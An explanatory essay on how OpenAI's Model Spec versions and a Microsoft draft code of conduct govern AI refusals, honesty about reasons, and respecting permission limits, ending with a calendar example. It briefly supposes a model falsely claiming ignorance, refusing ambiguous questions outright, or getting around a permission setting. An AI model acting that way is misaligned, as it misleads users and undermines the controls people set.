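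OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version organises the company's guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false claim of ignorance would clearly violate this value. The summary does not mention the reasons for the model's behaviour, so it is less clear whether giving a sincere but mistaken reason would also violate it.

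The new version also affects when a model should decline to answer. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification when it needs to. Someone who asks how far it is to Springfield might get distances to several Springfields instead of a refusal.

Mowshowitz finds the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but it is more specific about refusals. A model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then follow whatever other instructions it can. By contrast, *On OpenAI's Model Spec* notes that one of the sample replies in the first version, from 2024, avoided saying that the model would not help. The 2025 rule refers to exceptions for privileged information, such as a developer's confidential instructions,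 so a faithful reason may sometimes be one that the model should not reveal.

The 2025 Model Spec also commits OpenAI to being transparent about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, but mainly through the Model Spec itself. A user can therefore find out why the company wants its models to decline certain requests, but not why a model declined a particular question. The chain of thought might reveal this, but the company shows it to users only in summary, if at all. OpenAI says this is because it may contain material that breaks the rules and because competitors could benefit from it.

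The rules also differ in strength. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that in the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. Developers and users can override a user-level rule only explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. A developer who asks for short, confident answers might therefore keep a model from expressing uncertainty without explicitly overriding the guideline.

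Microsoft published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and is meant to guide model development from 2027. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

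This rule would require some refusals, and their wording matters. Suppose a user asks when their first meeting is tomorrow, and the model could read the calendar only by getting around a permission setting. Replying "I couldn't find your calendar" would wrongly suggest that the model lacked the ability, when a rule had stopped it. "I don't have permission to open your calendar" identifies the restriction, which the user can then lift.
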